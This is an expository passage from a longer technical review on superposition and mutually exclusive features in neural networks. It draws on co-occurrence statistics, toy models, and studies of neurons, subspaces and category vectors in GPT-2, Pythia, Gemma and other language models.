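| What counts as a feature | Number | Per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Each exclusive group | 2 | 0.17 |
| Each member of a group | 40 | 3.3 |
| Each pattern of one or two active members | 440 | 37 |

The choice of what to count also changes how beneficial exclusivity appears. Counting groups makes exclusivity look harmful, because 20 features count as one. Counting patterns gives a higher score to an SAE that fails to separate the groups. The middle row shows how many features a readout can recover separately, which is the relevant number if later layers use each member on its own.

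Counting bits avoids the choice, because the total is the same under all three descriptions. Each group is inactive on 25% of inputs and has one of its 20 equally likely members active on the rest, so specifying which member is active, if any, takes about 4.1 bits. Ignoring the members' graded values, the two groups carry 8.1 bits in total.

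## Text statistics: do sibling words exclude one another?

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose which features would exclude one another. Exclusion isn't guaranteed in natural text, because two words that can't fill the same position can still appear in the same passage, and may do so more often than chance would predict.

### Words that can replace one another

Linguists call words that can replace one another paradigmatically related. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) describes such words as typically occurring with the same neighbours but not with each other, and gives synonyms, antonyms and siblings as examples. For instance, "hot" and "cold" both appear before "water". This description fits single positions, which hold only one word each, better than whole sentences.

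Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, tested whole sentences. They took pairs of words from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, and counted how often both words appeared in the same sentence of a corpus of 17.7 million sentences. They then compared each count with the number that the words' separate frequencies predict. These are their results for nouns:

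| Relation | Pairs that differ significantly from chance | Average distance in words |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 99% | 15 |
| Part and whole | 92% | 22 |
| Synonyms | 88% | 25 |
| General and specific term | 75% | 26 |
| Unrelated | 36% | 30 |

"Man" and "woman", which are siblings as well as antonyms, had one of the two highest scores. But the method could not have found fully exclusive pairs, because Cao and colleagues left out the 11% of related pairs that they did not observe in the corpus and drew unrelated pairs only from words that share at least one sentence. Their test also detects deviations from chance in either direction, but the antonyms' scores are so high that only an excess of joint occurrences plausibly explains them. They did not test siblings as a separate category, so the result does not extend to siblings that are not antonyms, such as "poodle" and "beagle".

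### Word presence as a feature

Prieto and colleagues studied how a network represents words with such statistics. In their method, bag-of-words superposition, each feature is the presence of one word in a passage. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing very common words such as prepositions. Each input has a 1 for every listed word that appears in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and a 0 for the rest. They trained the standard toy model, with its ReLU, on about 1.6 million of these inputs. The features are known, as in artificial data, but their correlations come from real text.

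The names of the months do not exclude one another in this data. Each month appears more often with its neighbors in the calendar than with distant months. "January", for example, appears with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". Prieto and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the features for the twelve months. In the two leading directions, the months formed a circle in calendar order. A network with 1,000 dimensions learned directions for the months that formed the same circle.

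A linear decoder, which has no ReLU, recovered the months from the network's activations with an R² of 0.98, even though no two month directions were at right angles. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition.

The months probably take up close to twelve of the network's 1,000 dimensions, rather than two. The circle just lies in the plane where they vary most. A linear decoder could reach 0.98 with eleven dimensions only if the missing one held no more than about 2% of the months' combined variance, whereas an average one holds 8%. Other words in the passage may help the decoder a little, so the estimate of twelve could be slightly high.

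### How "December" helps the network read "Christmas"

Overlap between words that occur together can make a reading more accurate, which Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference. When "Christmas" is the only active word, their network gives it a reading of about 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "Day" have positive dot products with "Christmas", so their presence raises the reading. A negative bias prevents these words from producing a false "Christmas" when it is absent.

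The table shows the steps. Apart from the reading of 0.2, the values are invented.

| Words in the passage | Signal from "Christmas" | Interference | Bias | Reading after the ReLU | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Christmas, December, Day | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| December, Day | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| All twelve months | 0 | about 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

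In the last row, the winter months raise the reading for "Christmas" and the summer months lower it, so a passage that lists all twelve months does not produce a false positive.

In 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas", the other words helped the network reconstruct it more accurately. The effect was stronger for "Beatles". The network could barely reconstruct this word on its own but reached an R² above 0.5 in real passages, where the band members' surnames often accompany it. The drawback is that the network's estimate is too low for a word in an unusual context.

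In a purely linear network, this kind of help can make the readings exact. If the feature values, measured from their averages, vary in only m dimensions, a network with m dimensions can reconstruct them perfectly. The interference on feature i is then

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) xᵢ

which is exactly the part of the value that the feature's own signal doesn't supply. For twelve features spread evenly around a circle in two dimensions, ‖Wᵢ‖² is 1/6, so the other eleven features supply five sixths of each reading. This saves dimensions because the features are predictable from one another, not because they exclude one another.

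### Width, weight decay and passage length

Networks rely on constructive interference mainly when they have few dimensions or when training penalises large weights. If a network filters out interference separately for each feature, each direction needs a length of about one, and the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If it instead projects all the features onto m shared directions, the total is only m. For 10,000 words and 800 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 800. Weight decay penalises this total, so it favours shared directions.

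The experiments fit this argument. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Word frequency also affected how much the directions overlapped. As the researchers widened the network, the directions for the months moved towards right angles with one another first, while those for the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern.

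The effect was also stronger with longer passages. A linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output, and fewer principal components explained 95% of the variance in the data. The months or weekdays also formed circles in two other tests, one on a different corpus with passages of ten records and one with a small transformer trained to list every word so far. Both tests again used features that describe a stretch of text.

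A network can arrange words in clusters and circles without representing them accurately. Even words with an R² below 0.3 clustered by meaning, because the network had learned which topic they belong to without learning to identify them. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words reached an R² of 0.5 with a linear decoder, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. That is 5.7 words per dimension, but an R² of 0.5 is a much lower standard than 0.95. Prieto and colleagues did not train a comparison network on independent words with the same frequencies, so we can't tell how much the correlations contributed to this figure.

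### A synthetic year

The 12-feature experiment by Prieto and colleagues, in which the layout changed from a circle to antipodal pairs to separate dimensions as the network widened, used data that differ from real months in an important way. The generator picks a point on the calendar for each input and switches each month on with a probability that falls with its distance from that point. With the default settings, each month is active on about 36% of inputs, and pairs occur together as follows:

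| Pair | Inputs with both active | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring months | 25% | 13% |
| Months half a year apart | 0.5% | 13% |

Opposite months come close to excluding each other. The circle places them in opposite directions, as antipodal pairs do with anticorrelated features. The two arrangements differ mainly for neighbours, which overlap strongly on the circle but not when the pairs are at right angles. Placing opposite months in opposite directions agrees with the toy experiments on exclusive features, but real text contains no comparable reason for that placement.

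### Geometry from co-occurrence counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, measured how often words occur within 16 words of each other in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. They gave each pair of words the score

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words occur near each other and PᵢPⱼ is the value expected by chance. A score of 0 means chance, positive scores mean an excess, and a pair that never occurs together scores −2. Word2vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from its neighbours in text, approximately chooses vectors whose dot products match these scores.

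Karkada and colleagues assume that the co-occurrence score of two months depends only on the interval between them. They prove that the word vectors then consist of sine and cosine waves around the year, and that the slowest pair of waves forms a circle if it is also the strongest. The measured scores for months closely follow a curve that is positive at every interval, so even January and July occur near each other more often than expected by chance. Some pairs of historical years have negative scores, so some siblings do occur together less often than expected.

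The months can form a circle without direct information about how often they occur together. Karkada and colleagues set all the scores between months to zero and still obtained month vectors in the right order. Other seasonal words supplied the order, since "ski" tends to appear near winter months and "beach" near summer ones. Ten such words were enough, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not work. Zero is the score for chance and −2 the score for exclusion, so this test did not make the months exclusive. The accompanying mathematical argument would also cover exclusive months, provided that enough other words vary with the season. The layout of siblings can thus depend more on the words around them than on whether they exclude one another.

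In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry. They retested the months on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The predicted and measured vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled.

Storan and colleagues' study of chords in 371 Bach chorales comes closer to an exclusive group. Each position in a chord sequence holds one chord, so the 24 major and minor chords exclude one another there. But they counted chords one to three positions apart, so exclusion at a single position had no influence on the scores. The word studies also start counting one position away. The chord counts place the chords in the order of the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory, and the predicted layout matched the measured one with a cosine similarity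 of 0.98.

Which words occur together also depends on the type of text. In four stargazing guides, objects close together in the sky tended to occur near each other in the text. Storan and colleagues had selected these guides from 24 astronomy books because they fit this pattern. The Wikipedia sample was 130 times as large and showed almost no such pattern. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words lack the symmetry their theory requires.

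In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the approach to parents, children and siblings. They assume that the score of two nouns is positive, depends only on the number of steps between them in the WordNet hierarchy, and falls as that number grows. Average scores from Wikipedia, again using co-occurrences within 16 words, fit the curve 1.967 · e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps. The last column converts the fitted scores into frequencies.

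| Relation | Steps | Fitted score | Frequency compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 1 | 0.57 | 1.8 times |
| Siblings | 2 | 0.17 | 1.2 times |
| Cousins | 4 | 0.01 | 1.01 times |

On average, then, siblings occur near each other slightly more often than chance. The estimate is rough, because a word and its grandparent are also two steps apart. It may also be too high, because Nava and Wyart store scores only for pairs that occur together at least once, and a sparse table like this normally treats a missing entry as 0. A pair that never occurs together would then count as average instead of scoring −2, so the method would miss the siblings that exclude one another.

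If the dot products of word vectors equalled the fitted scores, two siblings would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08, so they would be almost at right angles and far from opposite. However, siblings do have opposite signs along some principal components. In an example with plants and animals, the first component is roughly constant, the second separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish. "Bird" and "fish" therefore have opposite signs on the components that separate them, but the same sign on the component that separates animals from plants.

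Nava and Wyart tested this prediction on many WordNet trees of 15 words each. The leading components of the word vectors matched the theory better than those of shuffled words. The output vectors of Google's small language model Gemma 2B also matched, but activations inside Gemma and Meta's Llama matched much less closely.

### Circles without correlation

Circles can also form when features are uncorrelated. To explain this, Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature lets a linear classifier detect whether something is present, such as the word "cat". A value-coding feature lets a linear decoder recover a number, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle.

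One network was trained to add whole numbers modulo 113, and another to give the compass direction between two of the 1,000 largest US cities. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between inputs. The first network still arranged the numbers in circles, and the second arranged the cities as a map. A linear decoder predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that encode the coordinates reduced the second network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%.

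These networks also show that exclusivity does not determine the layout. Each input slot of the adding network holds one of 113 numbers, so the numbers in a slot form an exclusive group, but the network arranges them in a way that helps it add.

Prieto and colleagues suggest comparing a layout with how often its features are active together. If the two match, correlation is the likely cause. If a layout appears without any correlations, the network probably uses the values in a calculation. The test is inconclusive for the months of the year, because calendar order matches the co-occurrence counts and a model would also need that order to work out which month comes five months after November.

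### Which way siblings should point

The networks in the toy experiments placed exclusive features in opposite directions, but features that describe a passage need not follow this pattern. Months, antonyms and, on average, WordNet siblings occur in the same passage more often than chance. If a network stored "January" and "July" in opposite directions, the two would cancel in every passage that mentions both. Shi and colleagues note that features often active together may need separate directions or may benefit from aligned ones, depending on the data and the training objective.

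Two sibling words can be positively correlated across all text and still appear together less often than chance within a topic. For example, dogs might come up in 2% of passages, and each of two breeds might appear in 10% of those.

| How the breeds behave in dog passages | Share of all passages with both | Compared with chance across all text |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 0.02% | 50 times |
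| Together a tenth as often | 0.002% | 5 times |
| Mutually exclusive | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the breeds are strongly anticorrelated within dog passages but positively correlated across the whole corpus. A network that already represents "dog" separately could reasonably use opposite directions for the parts that distinguish the two breeds. The full breed directions could still overlap positively because they include the shared dog part. This arrangement can't be inferred from counts over all text, which mix the effect of the topic with the relationship between the breeds.

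### What counts at single positions would show

None of these studies counted which features are active at the same position. Token identity needs no count, because two different tokens cannot both be the current token. But most words are so rare that two of them would seldom coincide even if they were independent, so exclusivity makes almost no difference for any single pair. A benefit could come only from the size of the whole group.

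Other features may stay active after the word that triggers them. When a sentence compares poodles with beagles, a feature for "poodle" might still be active at the word "beagles". Cao and colleagues found that noun antonyms in the same sentence are 15 words apart on average, so features that last for one or two words would seldom overlap with their opposites, while features that last for 20 words often would. The same two concepts could therefore be almost mutually exclusive in one layer of a model and regularly active together in another.

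A direct test would record which features are active at every position, count how often each pair of siblings is active together, and compare that count with the same two baselines used for capacity. The first baseline assumes independent features, and the second assumes siblings that share a parent but don't exclude each other. A count of zero would be good evidence of exclusivity if both baselines predict many joint occurrences. A count above the first baseline but below the second would match the middle row of the dog example. Word counts alone can't provide this information, because how long a feature stays active depends on the model.

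## Language models: tokens, phrases and other one-value-at-a-time variables

At every position in a text, a language model has to keep track of several variables that can each have only one value, so the possible values of each variable form an exclusive group. The position itself is a single number. The current and previous tokens are each one of about 50,000 in a typical vocabulary, and together they form one of about 2.5 billion possible pairs.

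The groups are very large, so most of their members are rare, and the theory's pattern count predicts only a modest gain from exclusivity. For 50,000 equally frequent tokens, about 9% more features fit in the same number of bits. If each token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of real text, the gain is about 13%.

### Phrases spread over several neurons

Language models read "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase has a meaning that neither word has alone. In 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for neurons that detect 21 such phrases in seven models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Here a neuron is one unit in the layers that process each position separately.

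Gurnee and colleagues chose the phrases from the 1,000 most common word pairs in a large text collection, leaving out pairs in which one word largely predicts the other. For each phrase, they collected up to 2,000 short passages that end with it and up to 8,000 that end with a pair containing only one of its words in the same place, such as "social media". They trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that can use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe uses the single neuron that best separates the phrase from the other pairs.

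Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but in a much wider sample of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher who checked only the strongest responses would have missed both phrases.

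Combinations of neurons were much more reliable. Three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security", but also to other inputs, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination in the sample. The table uses invented values to show why a sum can work.

| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
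| "social security" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A phrase that activates only A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A phrase that activates only B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| "social" and a different word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A threshold of 5 detects "social security" without error only because the phrases are mutually exclusive. If the phrases in the second and third rows occurred at the same position, their values would add up to 7, and the threshold would wrongly detect "social security".

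In principle, such combinations could let a layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, which has 8,192 neurons, represent about 11 million phrases. This assumes that every phrase uses three neurons and no two phrases share more than one. But each neuron would then have to detect about 4,000 phrases, and it can't do so in one step without also responding to other word pairs. A neuron that detects "social security" and "prime factors" by adding up evidence for each word also responds to "social factors" and "prime security". With 4,000 phrases made of different words, it would respond to 16 million pairs. The real limit must therefore be far below 11 million phrases.

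### Why the phrase study inferred superposition

A neuron can respond to many phrases without superposition, because a layer with fewer features than neurons could still store each feature along a direction that involves many neurons. To test whether individual neurons are meaningful units, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the neurons with random combinations of neurons and retrained the one-neuron probes. The 50 best real neurons detected the phrases more accurately than the 50 best random combinations. If neurons are meaningful units, a layer with more neurons than features would probably have a separate neuron for each phrase.

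The other part of their argument is that models must have more features than neurons. They argued this from examples rather than by counting features. GPT-3, for instance, has about 5 million neurons and probably recognises more people than that. This is plausible, but the study tested only 21 phrases in layers with thousands of neurons, so it doesn't measure how many features a model can effectively represent.

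The weights also provide some support. In an idealised model that packs many phrases into two dimensions, neurons need large input weights to magnify small differences and large negative biases to remove leaks. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the two for every neuron in all seven models. The early layers stood out, and they concluded that roughly the first quarter of the layers use much more superposition than the rest.

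### Exclusive, but also rare and on/off

Phrases are well suited to superposition because they are mutually exclusive, rare, either present or absent, and easy to detect. Gurnee and colleagues discuss most of these properties, but they didn't compare phrases with features that were equally rare and simple but not mutually exclusive, so their study can't show how much exclusivity contributed.

As with single words, exclusivity could matter only across the whole set of phrases. Suppose a layer represents so many phrases that one is active at almost every position. If the phrases were independent instead of exclusive, two or more would be active at about 26% of positions.

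The same study also found exclusive features that seem to have their own neurons. "French" and "German" rarely apply at the same position because a passage is usually in one language, but Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond almost only to French text. Switching off one such neuron raised the prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. So exclusivity alone doesn't ensure that features share neurons. This could be because languages, unlike phrases, are few, important and closer to graded features.

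### Splitting a layer into variables

Huang and Hahn looked for whole exclusive groups instead of individual members. In their toy model, each group had its own subspace, a set of dimensions at right angles to those of the other groups. If language models do the same, it should be possible to find the subspaces without knowing the features. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, has four steps:

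1. Run the model on ordinary text and collect its activations.
2. Rotate the activation space and divide it into blocks of 32 dimensions.
3. Within each block, find the nearest neighbour of each activation among about 400,000 others, and adjust the rotation to shorten these distances.
4. At intervals, measure how much each block reveals about each of the others, and merge blocks that share a lot of information. Stop when no such pair remains.

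Suppose a layer stores two groups of 20 exclusive on/off features. A block that contains exactly one group has only 20 possible points, so most activations have a close neighbour. A block that mixes dimensions from both groups has up to 400, one for each combination, so neighbours are further away on average. Shortening these distances therefore tends to separate the groups.

Huang and Hahn also justify the method without assuming exclusivity. The distance to the nearest neighbour roughly tracks entropy, which measures how unpredictable the activations in a block are. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the entropy of the separate blocks makes them less dependent on one another. By this argument, the method should also separate independent variables whose values don't exclude one another. Its success is therefore good evidence of separate variables, but only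 indirect evidence that the features within each one are mutually exclusive.

### Five tests in GPT-2 Small

Huang and Hahn applied the method to GPT-2 Small, an early language model whose layers have 768 dimensions. They tested the subspaces on two tasks where other researchers had already traced how the model finds the answer. In one, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

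The tests use patching. The researchers run the model on a sentence and on an altered version, for example with the two names swapped. They copy one subspace's values from the altered run into the original run and measure how much the output changes. If a single subspace holds the altered information, patching it should have a large effect and patching any other should have almost none.

Huang and Hahn summarise the result with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if a single subspace accounts for the whole effect. They consider scores above 0.6 good. Because a very large subspace could score well just by containing everything, they also recalculate it after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions or by its variance. The table averages the three versions. The strongest baseline builds subspaces from clusters of SAE features.

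| Information altered | Layer | Neighbour distance minimisation | SAE clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 5th | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Position of the repeated name | 7th | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Position of the repeated name | 9th | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Identity of the repeated name | 9th | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Last two digits of the starting year | 10th | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| **Average** | | **0.71** | **0.56** |

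The result is especially clear for the previous token, where patching one subspace changed the model's preference between the two names by 3.60 units and patching the next most effective subspace changed it by 0.03. The two tests in the ninth layer provide weaker evidence, because the SAE clusters scored higher on both without the adjustments for size and variance.

Huang and Hahn chose the settings for their method using these same five tests, which probably makes the score of 0.71 somewhat too high. But this doesn't explain the lead over the baseline, because 22 of the 24 combinations of settings they tried scored above 0.56, the best result among 13 versions of the baseline. The choice of text did matter, and the best score fell to 0.61 when they collected activations from a different text collection.

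### What the subspaces contain

To find out what a subspace represents, Huang and Hahn took an activation from one position in a text and searched about 1.2 million others for those that point in nearly the same direction within that subspace. They then looked for what the matching texts had in common. In the fifth layer, they found 11 subspaces:

| Content | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Current token | 96 |
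| Other recent context (four subspaces) | 128, 128, 96 and 64 |
| Previous token | 64 |
| Whether the current token has appeared before | 64 |
| Position in the text | 32 |
| Topic | 32 |
| No clear interpretation (two subspaces) | 32 and 32 |

For example, at the word "a" after "under" in a text about software licences, the previous-token subspace matched other positions that follow "under", while the topic subspace matched other texts about licences and permissions. Each subspace kept roughly the same role across inputs.

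The subspaces do not all behave like simple variables with separate, exclusive values. After "copyrighted work", the previous-token subspace resembled both positions that follow "work" and those that follow "copyright", so it seemed to hold two tokens at once. When the current token had not appeared before, the repetition subspace often represented that token instead. In the position subspace, the closest matches came from nearly the same position, so neighbouring positions have similar directions. This is more like one ordered quantity than a set of separate exclusive features.

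### Why the sizes don't give a count

If the subspaces distinguished every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000, they would hold roughly 520 values per dimension for the current token and 780 for the previous one. Such dense packing is possible in theory. By the random-direction formula, 64 dimensions can hold 50,000 mutually exclusive on/off features with overlaps of up to 0.82, which leaves a gap of 0.18 for a readout.

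But these ratios don't measure capacity. Huang and Hahn did not test how many different tokens a readout could recover from either subspace. Four other subspaces also contain recent context, so the 96 dimensions may not hold everything the layer represents about the current token.

The sizes also depend on the method, which starts with blocks of 32 dimensions and only merges them. Every size is therefore a multiple of 32, and the method can't isolate a variable that needs just two or three dimensions. In the toy model, where the correct size is known, the method started with blocks of two dimensions and assigned six to each group, although each group used only five.

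The method also assumes that subspaces are orthogonal, so it can't represent a layout in which groups share dimensions, such as the scheme in which children of exclusive parents reuse the same slots. If GPT-2 uses a layout like that, the method would either merge the groups or divide them badly.

For a direct count, researchers could train a readout on the previous-token subspace and record how many tokens it recovers to a stated accuracy.

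### Two sources of an answer in larger models

Huang and Hahn also applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, with starting blocks of 64 and 72 dimensions. No detailed account of these models' internal steps was available, so they used prompts that conflict with facts the models had learned in training. One prompt contains the false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and later a question about the field of his prize. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or answer "Physics" from its training.

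Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name removes the learned answer, because the model has learned no facts about the invented person. Replacing only the first mention breaks the link to the false claim. Huang and Hahn patched each subspace with activations from both altered prompts, using more than 500 prize winners for each model.

Without patching, Qwen copied the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time. Patching one 256-dimensional subspace with activations from the prompts that used only invented names raised this to 100%. Patching the same subspace from the other altered prompts left the answers almost unchanged. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, mainly affected copying from the prompt. Gemma also had subspaces that mainly affected one source.

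This suggests that the method also finds useful divisions in models about ten times the size of GPT-2 Small. The experiment provides little evidence about exclusivity, because it separates two processes and doesn't examine how many values share a subspace. Huang and Hahn caution that they don't know exactly what information these subspaces carry.

### Token vectors in wider models

Overlap is simpler to measure at the last step of a language model. A matrix called the language model head has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector and the final activation is the token's score. Liu and colleagues examined these vectors in the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, in models with about 100 million to about 70 billion parameters. They rescaled every vector to length one, squared the dot product of each pair and averaged the results. The average fell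 roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, but the data were noisy and the researchers did not fit a line to them.

Random vectors have the same average squared overlap, exactly 1/m. At a width of 1,000, the typical overlap is therefore about 0.03, far below what an exclusive group can tolerate. But the closest pairs, which are the hardest to tell apart, barely affect the average. If each of 50,000 tokens had ten near neighbours with overlaps of 0.7, the average at this width would rise by only about 10%. The measurement therefore can't show whether models pack some sibling tokens tightly.

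Liu and colleagues use the overlaps to explain why wider models make better predictions. They fitted a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^α to the prediction error of the four families, and found α = 0.91 ± 0.04. This is close to the value of 1 that their theory predicts if overlap causes the part of the error that shrinks as m grows. Shi and colleagues point out that this evidence fits one interpretation of the head but doesn't establish what causes the trend throughout the network.

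The explanation does not depend on tokens being mutually exclusive. Liu and colleagues trained their toy model on independent features, with one active on average in the main experiments. One of their derivations assumes exactly one active feature, but only to simplify the mathematics. When they raised the average number of active features to about 7.5, the error grew roughly in proportion and still depended on width in the same way.

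Later work qualifies this result. Above the critical width that Guo and colleagues identified, the error grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, while below it the error depends only weakly on width. Activating more features raises the critical width and so can change how much a wider model helps.

Tokens are also less exclusive at a model's output than at its input. Only one token comes next in a given text, but the final activation has to give high scores to every plausible continuation. For example, "I like" could continue with "cats" or "dogs". The current token can't be both, but the features "the next token may be *cats*" and "the next token may be *dogs*" are often active together. Liu and colleagues, who give this example, argue that training on such text pulls the vectors of the two words closer together, whereas the toy networks placed exclusive pairs in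 opposite directions.

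## Language models: categories and their members

Researchers can test whether sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" share dimensions by estimating one vector per category, then comparing siblings with each other and with their parent, "animal". This is more direct than measuring the average overlap between token vectors, which is too coarse to show this. The results suggest that siblings have a common component that represents their parent. They have not shown that models pack the remaining components, which distinguish the siblings, as tightly as toy networks do.

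### A vector for each category

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of category vectors and tested it on Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. They studied the token vectors of the language model head and treated a category as a set of tokens. For example, "Dog" and "Tiger" belong to "mammal", and every token in "mammal" also belongs to "animal".

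In their definition, adding the "animal" vector to the final activation must make animal words more likely relative to other words, without making mammals more likely relative to birds. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the vector.

Angles between token vectors are partly arbitrary. If we stretch all the token vectors along one axis and shrink the activations along it by the same factor, the angles change but the model's scores do not. Park and colleagues therefore fix the coordinates by transforming the vector γ(y) of each token y:

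g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Whitening subtracts the average token vector and rescales the space so that token vectors vary equally in every direction. It is meant to put concepts at right angles when they can vary independently, as a word's language and the sex of the person it describes can.

Park and colleagues estimate a category's vector using a form of linear discriminant analysis. To find the vector's direction, they start from the average of the category's whitened token vectors and give less weight to directions in which its members differ from one another. The vector's length is the average projection of the category's tokens onto that direction.

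### Right angles and simplices

The theory predicts that a parent's vector is at right angles to the difference between child and parent:

parent · (child − parent) = 0

Subtracting the vector for "animal" from the vector for "mammal" gives an offset that contrasts mammals with other animals. Adding the "animal" vector must not affect this contrast, so the offset and the "animal" vector must be at right angles. The vector for "bird" is the same "animal" vector plus a different offset.

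Park and colleagues also prove that a parent category's k mutually exclusive children form a simplex with k corners if the model can give them any combination of probabilities. The differences between the children then span k − 1 dimensions. The parent's direction adds one more, so the parent and its children fit into k dimensions.

A full simplex therefore saves only one dimension. For two siblings, the offsets form an antipodal pair, which takes one dimension instead of two. For 20 siblings, the simplex needs 19 dimensions, whereas Huang and Hahn's toy network stored 20 exclusive features in five.

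The saving is small because the model must be able to produce any combination of probabilities. Suppose a model stores the offsets for four pets as two antipodal pairs, with "dog" opposite "cat" and "snake" opposite "parrot". This takes two dimensions instead of three, but anything that raises the score of "dog" relative to the parent lowers that of "cat" by the same amount. As a result, the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" always have the same product as those of "snake" and "parrot". If the right prediction is 45% for "dog" and 45% for "cat", their product is about 0.2. The other two share the remaining 10%, so their product is at most 0.0025. The model can't make this prediction because the two products aren't equal.

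The difficulty arises because the model is uncertain about the next word. An earlier layer that only has to record which pet the text just mentioned could use the antipodal layout without this problem. Park and colleagues' theory does not cover such layers.

Even at the output, the condition can't hold for every set of tokens. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so it can't produce every combination of probabilities. The proof therefore applies only to sets of siblings that meet the condition, and Park and colleagues do not test which sets do.

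### The WordNet tests

To test the theory, Park and colleagues used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. The theory predicts a scaled projection of 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most categories, the projections averaged close to 1 for held-out members and close to 0 for random words. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors, so that each word had another word's vector, the average for held-out members also fell to about 0. Most categories therefore have a common component that extends to words not used to estimate it.

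The table shows how much adding the difference between two parent categories changes the log-odds between pairs of words, giving the average and standard deviation across pairs.

| Difference added | Change between these categories | Lower-level categories | Change between those categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal and reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal and food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
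| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete and player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

In the first row, the odds of an animal word against a plant word rise by a factor of about 170 on average, while the odds between mammals and reptiles barely change. The separation is less clean for individual words. With a standard deviation of 1.22, the odds between one mammal word and one reptile word often change by a factor of about three in either direction. This test also used vectors estimated from all the words, with none held out.

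Across the WordNet categories, each parent's vector was nearly perpendicular to its children's offsets, with cosines close to zero. When Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random category, the cosines were far from zero. This is expected because subtracting an unrelated vector of equal length from the child's vector gives a difference whose cosine with the subtracted vector is −0.71. A cosine near zero therefore means that the child's vector contains the parent's in full.

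Siblings also had similar vectors, as expected if they share a parent component. After shuffling, their vectors were almost at right angles, so this similarity depends on meaning. Nava and Wyart suggest word co-occurrence as a possible cause.

These tests measure angles and do not count the dimensions that each set of siblings occupies. Park and colleagues illustrate the simplex with a few animal classes, such as mammals, birds, fish and reptiles, using word lists that they generated with ChatGPT and checked by hand. Even the whole WordNet sample is too small to make categories share dimensions, since a space of 2,048 dimensions could give each of the 957 categories its own.

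### Nonsense categories form simplices too

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that these patterns are almost inevitable in a space with so many dimensions. They ran the original code with three controls:

- **Emotions:** Words for joy appeared at right angles to sadness, although the critics expected opposites to point in opposite directions.
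- **Nonsense:** Five categories of roughly 100 random words each formed a simplex, just as the animal classes had.
- **Untrained vectors:** Animal categories showed the same right angles and simplices when the token vectors were random.

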